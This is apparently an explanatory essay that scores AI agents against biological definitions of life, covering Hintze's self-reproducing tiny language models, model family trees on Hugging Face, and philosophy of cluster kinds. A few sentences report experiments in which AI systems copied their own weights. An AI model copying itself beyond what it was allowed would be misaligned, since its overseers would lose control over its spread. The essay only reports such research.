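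De Collibus also concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether AI is alive until artificial life is about as complex as biological life. He notes that researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode worm. Hintze agrees that fluency does not show that something is alive, but rejects the complexity requirement because viruses can evolve despite being far simpler than a nematode. De Collibus allows that a much more advanced language model in an artificial-life environment might one day reach the hallmarks of life. OpenLife is an early experiment of roughly that kind, though Masumori and colleagues do not claim that its agents are alive.

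### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Mayr attributed the unpredictability of living processes to several causes acting at once, and an agent that uses the internet is unpredictable for the same reason. Its results depend on its model, the websites it visits and the people who reply. The software that runs the model often adds some unpredictability by picking the next token partly at random, using the probabilities that the model calculates.

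Engineers can turn this random choice off, but the same prompt may still produce different answers. Karelin and colleagues trace the remaining variation to three causes that work together. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

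The order can vary because a graphics processor runs thousands of calculations at once, and they do not always finish in the same sequence. The network can then amplify the tiny difference. If two next words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can decide between them, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards.

Karelin and colleagues think this makes a model's runs "mortal", because nobody can repeat one exactly. They are responding to an argument that ordinary programs have nothing at stake, since people can always restore them without loss. But people can restart a saved agent, even if it then takes a different course.

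Karelin and colleagues also propose a test for lifelike behaviour. A system passes if it is unpredictable, still responds sensibly to its situation, and could not do so if engineers removed the randomness. They do not carry out the test, although it could be tried using slower methods that always calculate in the same order. They note that the variation has appeared alongside improvements in performance. But larger models tend to be more capable and also need more calculations in parallel, so size could explain both.

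Mayr did not require randomness to be useful, so unpredictability is "met" on both readings, whatever the result of Karelin and colleagues' test would be.

### The nine marks

| Item | Unit | Strict reading | Functional reading | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program (Koshland) | Running agent | Met with outside support | Met | Plans for the hardware (strict reading) |
| Adaptability (Koshland) | Running agent | Met with outside support | Met | Money and repairs that keep the agent running (strict reading) |
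| Pattern in spacetime (Farmer and Belin) | Running agent | Met | Met | – |
| Stored self-representation (Farmer and Belin) | Running agent | Met with outside support | Met with outside support | Software that reads the weights, and people or software that copy them |
| Functional interactions with the environment (Farmer and Belin) | Running agent | Met | Met | – |
| Complex and adaptive organisation (Mayr) | Running agent | Not met | Met with outside support | Engineers' designs, and machines that keep the parts working |
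| Predominantly qualitative phenomena (Mayr) | Running agent | Not met | Met | – |
| Evolved genetic program and teleonomic activity (Mayr) | Running agent | Not met | Met with outside support | Training, and goals that people set |
| Especially unpredictable processes (Mayr) | Running agent | Met | Met | – |

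## Reproduction, heredity and evolution

The remaining six items concern what passes from one generation to the next. They are Farmer and Belin's self-reproduction and ability to evolve, Koshland's improvisation, and Mayr's populations of unique individuals, common descent and natural selection. The weights file gets the mark for self-reproduction, since people copy it whenever they want another instance of a model. The other five are properties of populations, so the lineage gets those marks.

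### Why an exact copy cannot evolve

Companies copy a model's weights whenever they add a server, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can copy themselves.

An AI agent, like a computer virus, relies on the computer to copy it, so its score for self-reproduction is "met with outside support". The score is the same on both readings because Farmer and Belin accepted that computer viruses reproduce this way.

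Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals differ, that their offspring inherit some of the differences, and that those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Copying alone doesn't meet these conditions. If a company copies a weights file onto a thousand servers and half of the servers fail, the surviving copies are identical to the lost ones. The next round of copying starts from the same file, so the model doesn't change however often this happens.

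Organisms cannot avoid copying errors. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to lower the mutation rate, but only until greater accuracy takes too many resources or improves survival and reproduction too little for selection to outweigh chance. Hintze points out that a language model, unlike any organism, can lower its mutation rate to zero. A lineage that did so would lose no offspring to harmful mutations, but it would also stop evolving.

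Farmer and Belin thought the main difficulty in artificial life was finding the right combination of stability and variability. They worried about too little stability, since the slightest change destroyed most of the self-copying patterns people had made by 1990. Weights files, by contrast, are too stable.

### Language models that train their own offspring

Hintze tested several ways for a language model to reproduce with variation that its offspring could inherit. Most of the experiments used models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, which are small enough to retrain every generation.

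In the main experiments, each parent wrote out the kind of genome described earlier, a program that trains the next model. The child inherited the text but not the weights. Random choices in the parent's output sometimes caused mistakes, which were the mutations. Harmless mutations could persist. In one lineage, "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of that model's offspring had the new spelling.

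Hintze started with a poor replicator of this kind to find out whether selection could improve it. About 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. It had about 27,000 weights, roughly a millionth as many as the model in the energy measurements described earlier. Its genome included settings that a mutation could change without breaking the program.

A hundred of these models received equal amounts of compute. Each used part of it for its own training and the rest to produce offspring, with a fixed amount needed for each one. Software then drew the next hundred models at random from all the offspring. Nobody scored the models, so one could do better than another only by copying itself more accurately or by using less compute for training.

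After 16 generations, the models that still worked were making exact copies 92% of the time on average. The population had nearly died out earlier, when only 7 to 12 of the hundred models worked in generations 1 to 3. Two mutations explain the recovery. One made the network slightly wider, and the other increased how much it learned from each training step. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

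This was natural selection, because no person or program chose the better models. It also left less variation for later selection to act on, since most offspring were now identical to their parents.

The result depended on the criterion for choosing parents. In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen them by how little training they used. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

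### Adapting to something other than copying

Organisms adapt to much more than the need to copy their genes accurately. Hintze therefore followed three lineages, each with one kind of extra content in its genome: a short story, 100 facts, or a controller for a simple game. At each step in a lineage, one child replaced its parent.

In the game, an agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A string of 64 letters controlled its moves. Hintze selected for the game score alone and designed the genome so that these letters varied much more often than the rest of the genome. The lineage adapted to the task while continuing to reproduce, and its score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps. An ordinary program that mutated the same letters improved about as fast, so the language model gave no advantage in speed.

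Content that did not affect selection gradually decayed. The story lost its title, some words became misspelled, and two deletions helped shorten it from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. The lineage that carried the facts could answer questions about all 100 facts at the start, but only 84 after 300 steps. Even in the game lineage, selection did not remove a mutation that doubled the resources needed to make a copy, because resource use did not count there.

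### When the weights are the genome

Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly, with small random changes. The weights still produced a program, but the program copied and mutated the weights instead of training a new model. The program also contained a controller for the same game. A child inherited its parent's weights and used them to write its own program.

Hintze ran 400 populations of 100 models for up to 5,000 generations, at four mutation rates. The controllers' average score rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage to the copying program built up faster than selection removed it.

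Another twelve populations at that rate stopped mutating because an error had disabled the part of the program that changed the weights. Models with this error had an advantage, because their children received no new fatal mutations. But they copied themselves exactly, so they could no longer evolve. Hintze then ran 80 further populations in which any child identical to its parent was prevented from reproducing, and all of them died out.

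The lineage that mastered the game had avoided this problem because most of its variation was in the controller, where a mistake only lowered its score. When the weights were the genome, the same random changes affected both the controller and the ability to reproduce.

### A pretrained model teaches a child

The tiny models had learned little except their own genomes. Hintze also tested Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model with about 600 million weights already trained on ordinary text. It was too small to write a replicator on its own, so Hintze first trained it to reproduce one.

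The child began with random weights and learned to match its parent's predictions on text the parent had written. After about two billion tokens, its margin over chance on a set of benchmarks was around a third of its parent's. For example, if guessing scored 25% on a test and the parent scored 55%, a child with a third of the parent's margin would score 35%.

The child model learned to copy the genome much sooner than it learned what its parent knew. It was also more likely to keep the facts its parent was surest of. More training would help, but Hintze's measurements do not show whether the child would ever match its parent. They cover only one generation, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. Training 100 children on five times as much text would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card, so nobody has tested whether a population of such models would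 evolve.

| Way of reproducing | What offspring inherit | What varies | Basis of selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights file | All the weights | Nothing | None | Cannot evolve |
| Training from a genome, in a population | The genome | Errors in writing it out | Number of working offspring | Exact copying rose from 5.5% to 92% |
| Training from a genome, in single lineages | The genome and its extra content | Errors in writing it out | Cheap and accurate copying, or the game score | The game controller became perfect, and unselected content decayed |
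| Copying and mutating the weights | The changed weights | Random changes to the weights | Game score, if the program worked | Populations died out, stopped mutating or stalled |
| Teaching a child | The genome and some knowledge | Errors in writing out the genome | None, since only one generation was measured | About a third of the parent's margin over chance |

A tiny language model can evolve by natural selection if someone builds it for that purpose. An AI model wrote the first genomes, and the surrounding software ran every program, as a host cell does for a virus. Hintze concludes that such replicators meet the Darwinian definition of life, apart from its requirement that life be chemical.

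The experiments do not show that deployed agents evolve. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and its developers decide what the next model will learn. Size is also an obstacle, since the smallest model that wrote a working replicator had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the one that passed on only part of its knowledge. The tiny models' success therefore does not count toward AI agents' scores.

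### Descent among published models

AI models already have lineages, though people do most of the work of producing them. Developers often fine-tune a published model (train it further for a particular use) and then publish the result. The sharing platform Hugging Face had about 3.27 million models in November 2026, according to Ritch (2026) in *Spanner*.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the parent models listed on Hugging Face to build family trees from 1.86 million models. Some branches were nearly 40 generations deep. One tree began with an IBM model, Granite 3.1, and had 147 members. The original model had 18 children, but only two had children of their own.

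Models in the same family had more traits in common than models picked at random, but siblings were more like each other than like their parent. Random mutation would normally make siblings less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would have its own changes. Laufer and colleagues infer that the changes are fast and tend to go in the same direction. For example, licences became less restrictive, and models that listed many languages gave rise to models that listed only English.

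Laufer and colleagues suggest that such trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. The trends need not result from natural selection. If most developers make the same change to a model, its descendants will shift in that direction even if every version leaves the same number of offspring.

The traits also came from the models' labels and descriptions, not their weights. A developer can change a licence label without changing the model. Software writes some of the descriptions, which could make sibling models look more alike than they are.

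Ritch compared models' weights directly, using a distance measure that ignores rearrangements that don't affect a model's output. The distance is 0 for identical models and close to 1.57 for unrelated ones. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, the measure identified 82 of 83 known parent–child pairs. Only 2 of 101 parent labels on Hugging Face were completely inconsistent with the measured distances, although several other models were closer to a different parent than the one listed. The labels that Laufer and colleagues relied on therefore seem mostly right, but this was a small check.

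The table shows Ritch's median distances beside those from PhyloLM, an earlier method for comparing the text that models produce. The two columns use different scales.

| Relationship | Distance between weights | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Model trained by distillation and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Separately trained models from the same developer | 1.568 | 0.779 |
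| Separately trained models from different developers | 1.568 | 1.159 |

A fine-tuned model inherits most of its parent's weights with small changes. In distillation, a model learns from a teacher's outputs, so it can behave like the teacher without inheriting any weights. The table's figures for distillation come from only a few pairs. Separately trained models from one developer have unrelated weights but behave more alike than models from different developers, probably because each developer reuses data and methods.

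Weights can also lose evidence of their ancestry. Ritch compared two training runs that began with the same random weights and used nearly the same text. The distance between them grew from 0 to 1.55, which is almost the distance between unrelated models. By contrast, biologists can still find evidence in DNA of ancestors that lived billions of years ago.

Ritch's measure does not show which of two related models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes another method, MoTHer, that infers the direction of descent from the distribution of weight values. Both methods need access to the weights, so outsiders cannot use them on closed commercial models.

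### Families and individuals

Biologists classify organisms by ancestry, even when relatives look very different. People usually group AI models by company and product name, so a group can include models with unrelated weights. Developers also merge models, which Laufer and colleagues compare to sexual reproduction because the result has two or more parents. Ritch compares merging to hybridisation and to the transfer of genes between organisms that are not parent and child. Models can therefore still have ancestry when developers merge them, but their history is not always a simple tree.

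Mayr's criterion of common descent is "not met" on the strict reading, because it refers to the shared ancestry of life on Earth. On the functional reading it is "met with outside support", because fine-tuned models form families but people produce each generation. A model trained from random weights starts a new family.

Mayr's hallmark of unique individuals is harder to apply to things that people can copy exactly. In a passage of the 1982 book quoted by Hey (2011), Mayr extended uniqueness to the stages of an individual's life and wrote that perhaps no two cells in a body are completely identical. Copies of a weights file are identical, and Ritch found one model on Hugging Face that was an exact copy of another under a different name.

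Two agents with the same weights can still have different memories and instructions, a little like identical twins with different experiences. But Mayr was interested in populations whose members also differ in what they inherit. Published models differ in this way, mainly because developers train them on different data for different uses. The hallmark is therefore "not met" on the strict reading and "met with outside support" on the functional reading.

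### Can deliberate revision replace natural selection?

Developers change models on purpose. They choose the training data, decide which responses to reward, test several versions and release the ones they prefer. If users find a weakness or need something new, developers can train another version without waiting for a useful mutation to arise by chance.

To Koshland, mutation and selection no longer seemed to work on humans as they once had, because people had become more compassionate. He imagined a council of wise people that would deliberately change the human program, perhaps in combination with longer lives. If that would count as improvisation in his sense, training a new version of a model should count too.

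Unlike the humans on the council, who would be changing their own species, developers are not part of the lineage they change. Language models now help with this work, but developers still direct most changes to the weights. Improvisation is therefore "met with outside support" on both readings, since Koshland did not require mutation and selection even in his explanation of the pillar.

Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to evolve partly in a Lamarckian way, named after the biologist Lamarck, who believed that a giraffe could stretch its neck and pass the extra length on to its offspring. In their version, the giraffe would realise that a longer neck would be useful and alter its offspring's genes. They thought such evolution would be much faster than natural selection, as human cultural evolution has been, because it can pass on what individuals learn and use conscious design.

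They predicted that people would first modify the genomes of artificial organisms for commercial purposes, and that the organisms might later modify their own. Current AI models mostly fit the first stage. Hintze describes a possible later stage, in which a model would copy its weights and train the copy further on text that it had inherited and changed. Hintze did not test this, and would call it Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution.

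Farmer and Belin also wrote that cars "evolve" when engineers revise their blueprints. Evolution by design therefore seems too easy a test for life, because nobody thinks a series of car models is alive. Fine-tuned AI models have a stronger claim to heredity than cars do, since each one starts with billions of values that its parent learned, while a factory builds every new car from parts.

Bedau gives a more general reason for accepting mechanisms other than natural selection. On his theory, the primary form of life is a system that keeps producing new kinds of adaptation as its surroundings change. He argues that Lamarckian selection and some forms of learning could do this. Natural selection sometimes doesn't, because a population can settle into a stable state in which new mutations produce only minor variations.

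However, Bedau requires adaptations to serve the adapting system's own goals, which include at least survival. He also denies that things such as cars are alive merely because people create and maintain them. AI developers revise models mainly to make them useful to customers, so a lineage of models might adapt continually and still not count as alive under his theory.

Domesticated species weaken this objection. Farmers breed wheat for their own benefit, but wheat is alive, and the traits farmers like have helped it spread. A model that people find useful also tends to leave more copies and descendants. People have replaced much of the natural selection on wheat, but the plants still make their own seeds and mutate without anyone's help. People and their computers copy AI models, select among them and produce most of their variation. Wheat that survived in an abandoned field would continue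 to evolve, while an abandoned weights file would stay the same.

The ability to evolve is "met with outside support" on both the strict and functional readings, because Farmer and Belin allowed that computer viruses evolved through their programmers, though not naturally. Mayr's hallmark is narrower, because he meant that natural selection had shaped an organism's ancestors. It has not shaped the ancestors of present AI agents, so the strict mark is "not met". The functional mark is "met with outside support", because developers and users favour some versions over others and later models inherit the results.

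### The six marks

| Item | Unit | Strict reading | Functional reading | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reproduction (Farmer and Belin) | Weights file | Met with outside support | Met with outside support | Computers that copy the file, usually at people's request |
| Ability to evolve (Farmer and Belin) | Lineage | Met with outside support | Met with outside support | Developers who make and select changes |
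| Improvisation (Koshland) | Lineage | Met with outside support | Met with outside support | Developers who revise the weights |
| Populations of unique individuals (Mayr) | Lineage | Not met | Met with outside support | Developers who train models differently |
| Common descent (Mayr) | Lineage | Not met | Met with outside support | People who derive new models from old ones |
| Product of natural selection (Mayr) | Lineage | Not met | Met with outside support | Selection by developers and users |

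## The total score and how far it can be trusted

The marks for all 23 items total from 4 to 22 points, depending on the scoring rules. In the table, "met" always earns one point, and "met with outside support" earns either zero or one.

| List | Strict, support excluded | Strict, support counted | Functional, support excluded | Functional, support counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koshland (out of 7) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
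| Farmer and Belin (out of 8) | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Mayr (out of 8) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| All items (out of 23) | 4 | 13 | 7 | 22 |
| All items, one running agent only (out of 23) | 4 | 10 | 7 | 16 |

Farmer and Belin's list gives the same totals on both readings because its criteria don't depend on what an organism is made of. On the strict reading of Mayr's list, outside support makes no difference, because an agent meets one hallmark without help and misses the other seven completely. Mayr's unique macromolecules are the only item that an agent misses under every rule.

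### One agent or a whole lineage

The highest total, 22, combines 16 points from the running agent, one from the weights file and five from the lineage. A single running agent scores between 4 and 16. Hintze cites an experiment in which AI systems copied their own weights. A scorer could credit such an agent with self-reproduction, which would raise its maximum to 17.

Five items change from "not met" to "met with outside support" when the unit is a lineage instead of one agent. Farmer and Belin's ability to evolve and Koshland's improvisation change on both readings, while Mayr's unique individuals, common descent and natural selection change only on the functional reading. A lineage scores only on these five items, because it does not run on electricity or respond to an error message, as its members do.

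So no single thing scores 22. Abbott and Persson found this fault in textbook lists, and it affects organisms too, because a single bacterium or hen cannot evolve by mutation and selection.

Bedau's theory offers a defense of the combined total. He regards an evolving population as the primary form of life, and organisms as alive in a secondary sense because such a population produces and sustains them. On this view, a mule is alive because of its connection to fertile animals. A scorer could similarly treat an agent and its lineage as two parts of one system.

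The connection is much looser for an agent, however. A bacterium produces the next member of its lineage by dividing, whereas a running agent usually has no part in producing the next model. An agent can also change lineages if engineers connect its harness to another company's model. It keeps its notes and instructions but depends on weights with a different ancestry. The combined total is still useful for comparing agents with organisms, as long as the organisms also get credit for their lineages.

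### The rule that matters most

Counting outside support changes the total more than any other choice. It adds 9 points on the strict reading and 15 on the functional reading. Switching from the strict to the functional reading adds 3 points without support and 9 with it. Leaving out the weights file and lineage removes at most 6. Mayr's list is an exception, because switching readings can change its total by 6 points and counting support can change it by only 5.

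Hintze gives a reason to count support. No known organism builds itself from nothing, although people often assume that a self-replicator must. Humans, for example, need a mate and food containing the amino acids their bodies cannot make.

The scoring rules allow for this, since an organism keeps the full mark if it carries out the process itself. Viruses are the harder case, because their hosts carry out most of the processes. Hintze considers viruses clearly alive, but the biologists in the Lund survey were evenly divided. So biologists have not settled, for viruses, the choice that most affects an agent's total.

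### Four familiar cases on Koshland's list

Comparing agents with more familiar things makes the totals easier to judge. The next table gives scores for a bacterium, a mule, a virus and a candle flame on Koshland's seven pillars. As before, the lineage gets the mark for improvisation. The virus gets credit for what it does inside a host cell, just as an agent gets credit for what it does while running.

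| Pillar | Bacterium | Mule | Virus | Candle flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Met | Met | Met with outside support (strict); met (functional) | Not met |
| Improvisation | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Compartmentalization | Met | Met | Met with outside support | Not met |
| Energy | Met | Met | Met with outside support | Met |
| Regeneration | Met | Met | Not met | Not met (strict); met (functional) |
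| Adaptability | Met | Met | Met with outside support | Not met |
| Seclusion | Met | Met | Met with outside support | Not met |

The gut bacterium *E. coli* is the easiest case. Koh and Ling (2023), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, find that it meets every item on a similar checklist. They cite experiments in which it adapted to salt, food additives and antibiotics. Seclusion needs the most explanation, because *E. coli* has no separate compartments for its reactions. Instead, proteins inside the cell act as scaffolds that keep the reactions apart.

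A mule meets every criterion on Koshland's list except improvisation, because mules have no lineage of their own. Each new mule descends from a horse and a donkey, not from earlier mules. Farmer and Belin's list makes an exception for organisms with fertile relatives, but Koshland's does not.

A virus's genes do not describe the cell machinery that reads them, so under strict scoring a virus gets the same mark for program as an agent. The Macmillan textbook passage *A virus is genetic material in need of a cell* explains that a virus has a protein coat and sometimes a fatty envelope, but cannot harness energy or control what crosses its boundary. The host compensates for this and supplies most of the chemistry a virus uses to respond to its surroundings. Viruses get full credit for improvisation because they mutate and undergo selection without anyone choosing the changes.

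The mark for regeneration is less certain. A damaged virus does not rebuild itself, but infected cells make new viruses, and Koshland counted "starting over" as a way for living systems to regenerate. A scorer who counted the new viruses as regeneration would change the mark to "met with outside support".

The flame does surprisingly well on energy. According to NSTA, the US science teachers' association, its heat melts wax, which rises up the wick, vaporises and burns. The heat also creates an air current that brings in oxygen. The flame therefore releases the energy itself, as a cow does when it digests grass. It also continually replaces the hot gas it consists of, which counts as regeneration on the functional reading. It fails on the strict reading, because Koshland meant that a system follows a plan to replace worn parts such as proteins.

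A candle's air current depends on gravity, so in near-weightless conditions the flame soon goes out for lack of oxygen (Europhysics News, 2011). Gravity does not count as outside support in the scores, because every organism also relies on the physical conditions around it.

| Total out of 7 | Strict, support excluded | Strict, support counted | Functional, support excluded | Functional, support counted |
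|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Mule | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Virus | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Candle flame | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AI agent and its lineage | 0 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The bacterium's and mule's totals don't change from rule to rule, and the flame's changes by only one point. The agent's total ranges from 0, below the flame's, to 7, equal to the bacterium's and above the mule's. Few people would accept either ranking. If the scores included only individuals, improvisation would drop out, and the agent's highest total would tie with the bacterium's and mule's at 6.

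### Overlapping items

Adding up all 23 items counts some properties more than once. For example, Mayr's natural selection, Koshland's improvisation, and Farmer and Belin's ability to evolve all concern evolutionary change. The earlier comparison of the three lists sorted their items into 15 topics, six of which contain items from more than one list.

Merging the items in each topic can raise or lower the score, depending on the rule for giving credit. On the strict reading with support counted, the agent and its lineage score 13 out of 23, or 57%, before merging. If they must satisfy every item in a topic to get credit for it, they score 5 out of 15, or 33%. They get credit for energy, response to surroundings, reproduction, unpredictability and form over material. If one item per topic is enough, they also get credit for a stored plan, evolutionary change, relations between parts and staying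 intact, which raises the score to 9 out of 15, or 60%.

Merging makes little difference on the functional reading with support counted. Either method changes the total from 22 out of 23 to 14 out of 15.

Abbott and Persson also merged criteria, but on statistical grounds. Among the 32 things they scored, everything that had metabolism also grew and responded to stimuli, so they treated these three criteria as one in most of their analyses. An AI agent does not fit that pattern, since it responds to stimuli but has no metabolism of its own and does not grow. Merging the three criteria would therefore hide one of the main differences between organisms and machines.

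### Easy items and equal weights

A simple count also gives every item the same weight, though none of the three lists comes with an argument for this. Abbott and Persson's results suggest that some criteria are much better than others at separating living from lifeless things. They measured how closely each criterion matched the usual classification, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When they classed viruses and other doubtful cases as non-living, feeding and homeostasis both scored 1, while order scored 0.34. Order fell to 0.15 when they classed those cases as living.

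These figures come from a small sample, and the researchers chose which things to include. Even so, the figures make it hard to defend giving order and homeostasis one point each.

The items that agents meet most easily are not very selective. On the strict reading, an agent meets only four without outside support: pattern in spacetime, interdependence of parts, functional interactions with the environment, and unpredictability. A self-driving car arguably meets all four. Mechanics can replace its parts one by one while its design stays the same, its parts depend on one another, it responds to traffic, and nobody can predict exactly what it will do on a busy road. An agent's lowest total is therefore about what any complex, responsive machine would get.

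### No pass mark

Even a fair total would not show whether an agent is alive, because none of the lists sets a pass mark. Koshland came closest, since all seven pillars seemed necessary to him, but requiring all seven would exclude mules.

Koh and Ling turned the pillars into a definition that a system can meet. They added a second clause for incomplete systems that contain a program and can become part of a living system, so viruses count as alive. They also read the pillars very loosely. For example, they compared each instruction a computer executes to a chemical reaction, and each procedure in a program to a separate chain of reactions, so ordinary code counts as having seclusion.

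They concluded that a computer virus that loads itself when the machine starts can be as alive as a bacterium. Alavi and colleagues used a similarly loose reading when they matched every pillar to something in AI. A full score on a loose enough reading therefore doesn't set AI agents apart, since a short program from the floppy disk era can also get one.

### Why the individual marks are still useful

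The best reply to these objections is that a list shows exactly where something differs from clear cases of life, even if the total means little. On the functional reading of Koshland's list with support excluded, the agent, the virus and the flame all score 2, but each meets a different pair of criteria: the agent meets program and adaptability, the virus program and improvisation, and the flame energy and regeneration. The agent and the virus have a stored plan but rely on something else to power it, while the flame releases its own energy but has no plan.

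Malaterre and Chartier's *Beyond categorical definitions of life* builds a profile of this kind from 30,622 biology articles. It measures how strongly the words for bacteria, viruses and five other things are associated with eight groups of properties. Viruses scored higher than bacteria on two groups, interactions with humans and interactions with plants and animals, and lower on the other six, which included metabolism and the ability to evolve. Saying only that viruses are less alive than bacteria would hide this difference.

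The method measures what biologists write about, so the high scores for interactions may partly reflect how many of them study disease. Malaterre and Chartier acknowledge that human interests could influence these results, but think the interactions are a real part of what viruses and bacteria do.

Individual marks can also show progress that a total would miss. Suppose engineers built an agent that generated its own electricity and repaired its own hardware. It would be much more like an organism than present agents are, and its marks for energy and regeneration would change from "met with outside support" to "met". But its functional total on Koshland's list, counting criteria met with outside support, would still be 7, the maximum that present agents already reach.

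## Life as a cluster of properties that occur together

The properties occur together in organisms, although a score treats each one separately. A bacterium, an oak and a whale look nothing alike, yet each stores a genetic program, uses energy, repairs itself and responds to its surroundings. Some philosophers think this regularity makes life a natural kind even though no strict definition fits it. They call it a cluster kind, meaning that its members share many properties from a set but don't need to have all of them.

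### Boyd's account of clusters

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed the best-known version of this idea, the homeostatic property cluster, and applied it to biological species. Mallards, for example, typically quack, waddle and have webbed feet. A mute or one-legged mallard lacks some of these properties but is still a mallard.

Boyd's account requires a family of properties that often occur together and a mechanism that keeps them together. Either having some of the properties makes the others more likely, or an underlying process tends to produce them all. Boyd called such mechanisms homeostatic, by comparison with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. The grouping must also be useful for inference and explanation. For example, someone who hears a quack from an unseen animal can reasonably expect it to have webbed feet.

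Boyd's 1991 definition, which Slater (2014) quotes in *Natural Kindness*, makes the mechanism part of what defines the kind. Boyd's examples of mechanisms for species include interbreeding, shared selection pressures and limits on how an embryo can develop.

A bare list records that mallards quack and have webbed feet, but it gives no reason to expect a bird with one property to have the other. It also leaves the reader to decide how much a missing property matters. Under Boyd's account, the reader looks at causes instead. A mallard may lack a leg because of an injury, but its other properties still come from the process that produces mallards.

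The account also differs from a strict definition, such as one that defines water by its molecular structure. Every sample of water has that structure, and it explains water's other properties. In Boyd's clusters, a cause makes the properties occur together reliably, but with exceptions. If they had come together by pure chance, they would not help predict anything.

Not every natural kind fits this description. All up quarks have the same charge and spin, and Slater points out that this may be a basic law, with no mechanism behind it. Many philosophers have nonetheless treated Boyd's account as a theory of all natural kinds. Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that this popular version is not Boyd's own.

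A single cell shows how the account could apply to life. Its genes specify enzymes, the enzymes run its metabolism, and the metabolism supplies material for its membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes concentrated enough to work. A cell that loses one of these soon loses the rest, so anyone who finds a working metabolism has good reason to expect a boundary and a program too.

### Diéguez's argument by elimination

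*¿Es la vida un género natural?* (Diéguez 2008) extended Boyd's account from species to life as a whole. In 2013, Diéguez argued for the same view by elimination. He held that if life is not a cluster kind, it must be a folk concept, a convention or an individual, and argued that it is none of these.

A folk concept is an everyday idea that may not match anything in science. "Creepy-crawly", for example, covers spiders, worms and beetles, which zoologists put in different groups. If "life" were like this, scientists would eventually replace it with several more precise terms. In a 2008 footnote, Diéguez granted that nobody could rule this out in advance, but he saw no evidence for it. Soler Parra (2019) reports in *Defining life as a non-essentialist natural kind* that the philosopher Edouard Machery has since offered evidence for it, arguing that different disciplines already use different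 scientific concepts of life.

Diéguez finds it implausible that life is a convention, like the rules of football or the official time in Spain. If it were, scientists could settle whether a sample from another planet was alive by taking a vote, yet astrobiologists expect to learn something about life from finding it there. Doubtful cases such as viruses don't make life a convention either. Gold was not a matter of choice before chemists knew about atomic numbers, even though they could not always tell whether a sample was gold.

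The last option treats life as an individual, meaning one particular thing spread out in space and time. The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull had proposed this for species. On their view, a tiger is a part of its species, as a hand is part of a body, rather than an example of a type. Life on Earth fits the description fairly well, since it had a beginning, changes over time and has parts that interact. Diéguez objects that life might have begun separately on two planets, and that it would be strange to call the results parts of one whole if they had formed without any contact.

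But they could be two individuals. The philosophers María Ferreira Ruiz and Jon Umerez, who also defend a cluster view, make this criticism of Diéguez. According to Soler Parra, Mariscal and Doolittle accept the consequence. They hold that each independent origin would produce its own "Life" with a capital L, and that any grouping of these Lives would serve researchers' needs rather than reflect a deeper fact.

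The list of options is also incomplete. Diéguez admits in another footnote that life might be some other sort of thing or process, as languages and scientific theories arguably are. Amilburu Martínez and Soler Parra (2021), in *Géneros naturales y definición de vida*, reject the choice between natural and conventional kinds. They draw on Dupré's idea that kinds are "promiscuous", meaning that people can sort the same organisms in several ways, depending on their interests, and each way picks out real similarities. For example, an ecologist might group whales with sharks as large ocean predators, while a geneticist groups them with hippos.

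Another gap is that life may have an essence that nobody has found. Cleland and Chyba leave this possibility open when they compare biology today with chemistry before molecular theory. Diéguez's example of gold even supports them, because early chemists knew gold by a cluster of properties such as its colour, weight and softness, and it turned out to have a strict definition.

Diéguez's argument therefore gives reasons to take the cluster view seriously, but it doesn't eliminate every rival. He also concedes that Boyd's account seems to make each animal a natural kind of its own, since a single animal is a set of properties that homeostasis keeps together. He considers this a smaller problem than those of the other options.

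### Stability instead of mechanism

Slater agrees that the life sciences need clusters but thinks Boyd is wrong about what must hold them together. His first objection is that a mechanism is not enough. Even a thermostat, a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, won't keep a guest room warm if faulty wiring keeps cutting its power. A robot could switch the thermostat back on each time, but then something would have to keep the robot working. The guest needs a steady temperature, and having a mechanism doesn't guarantee one.

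Mechanisms also raise a problem of circularity, which Slater takes from the philosopher Carl Craver. On Boyd's account, liver cells in two people belong to the same kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains them. But each body has its own mechanism, so we still need to explain what makes the two mechanisms the same kind. If the answer appeals to a further mechanism, the same question comes up again.

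A mechanism is also not always necessary to keep properties together. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical but do not interbreed, so interbreeding cannot explain why the two species stay alike. They inherited their shared features from a common ancestor. Slater suggests that such features can persist because nothing has disturbed them, even if no process actively restores them.

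Slater therefore asks only that the cluster have what he calls "cliquish" stability, which means that finding some of the properties makes it probable that the rest are present. If five friends always go around together and you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there as well, however long the group stays. A thing can later lose all the properties, as an organism does when it dies, without making the cluster any less stable.

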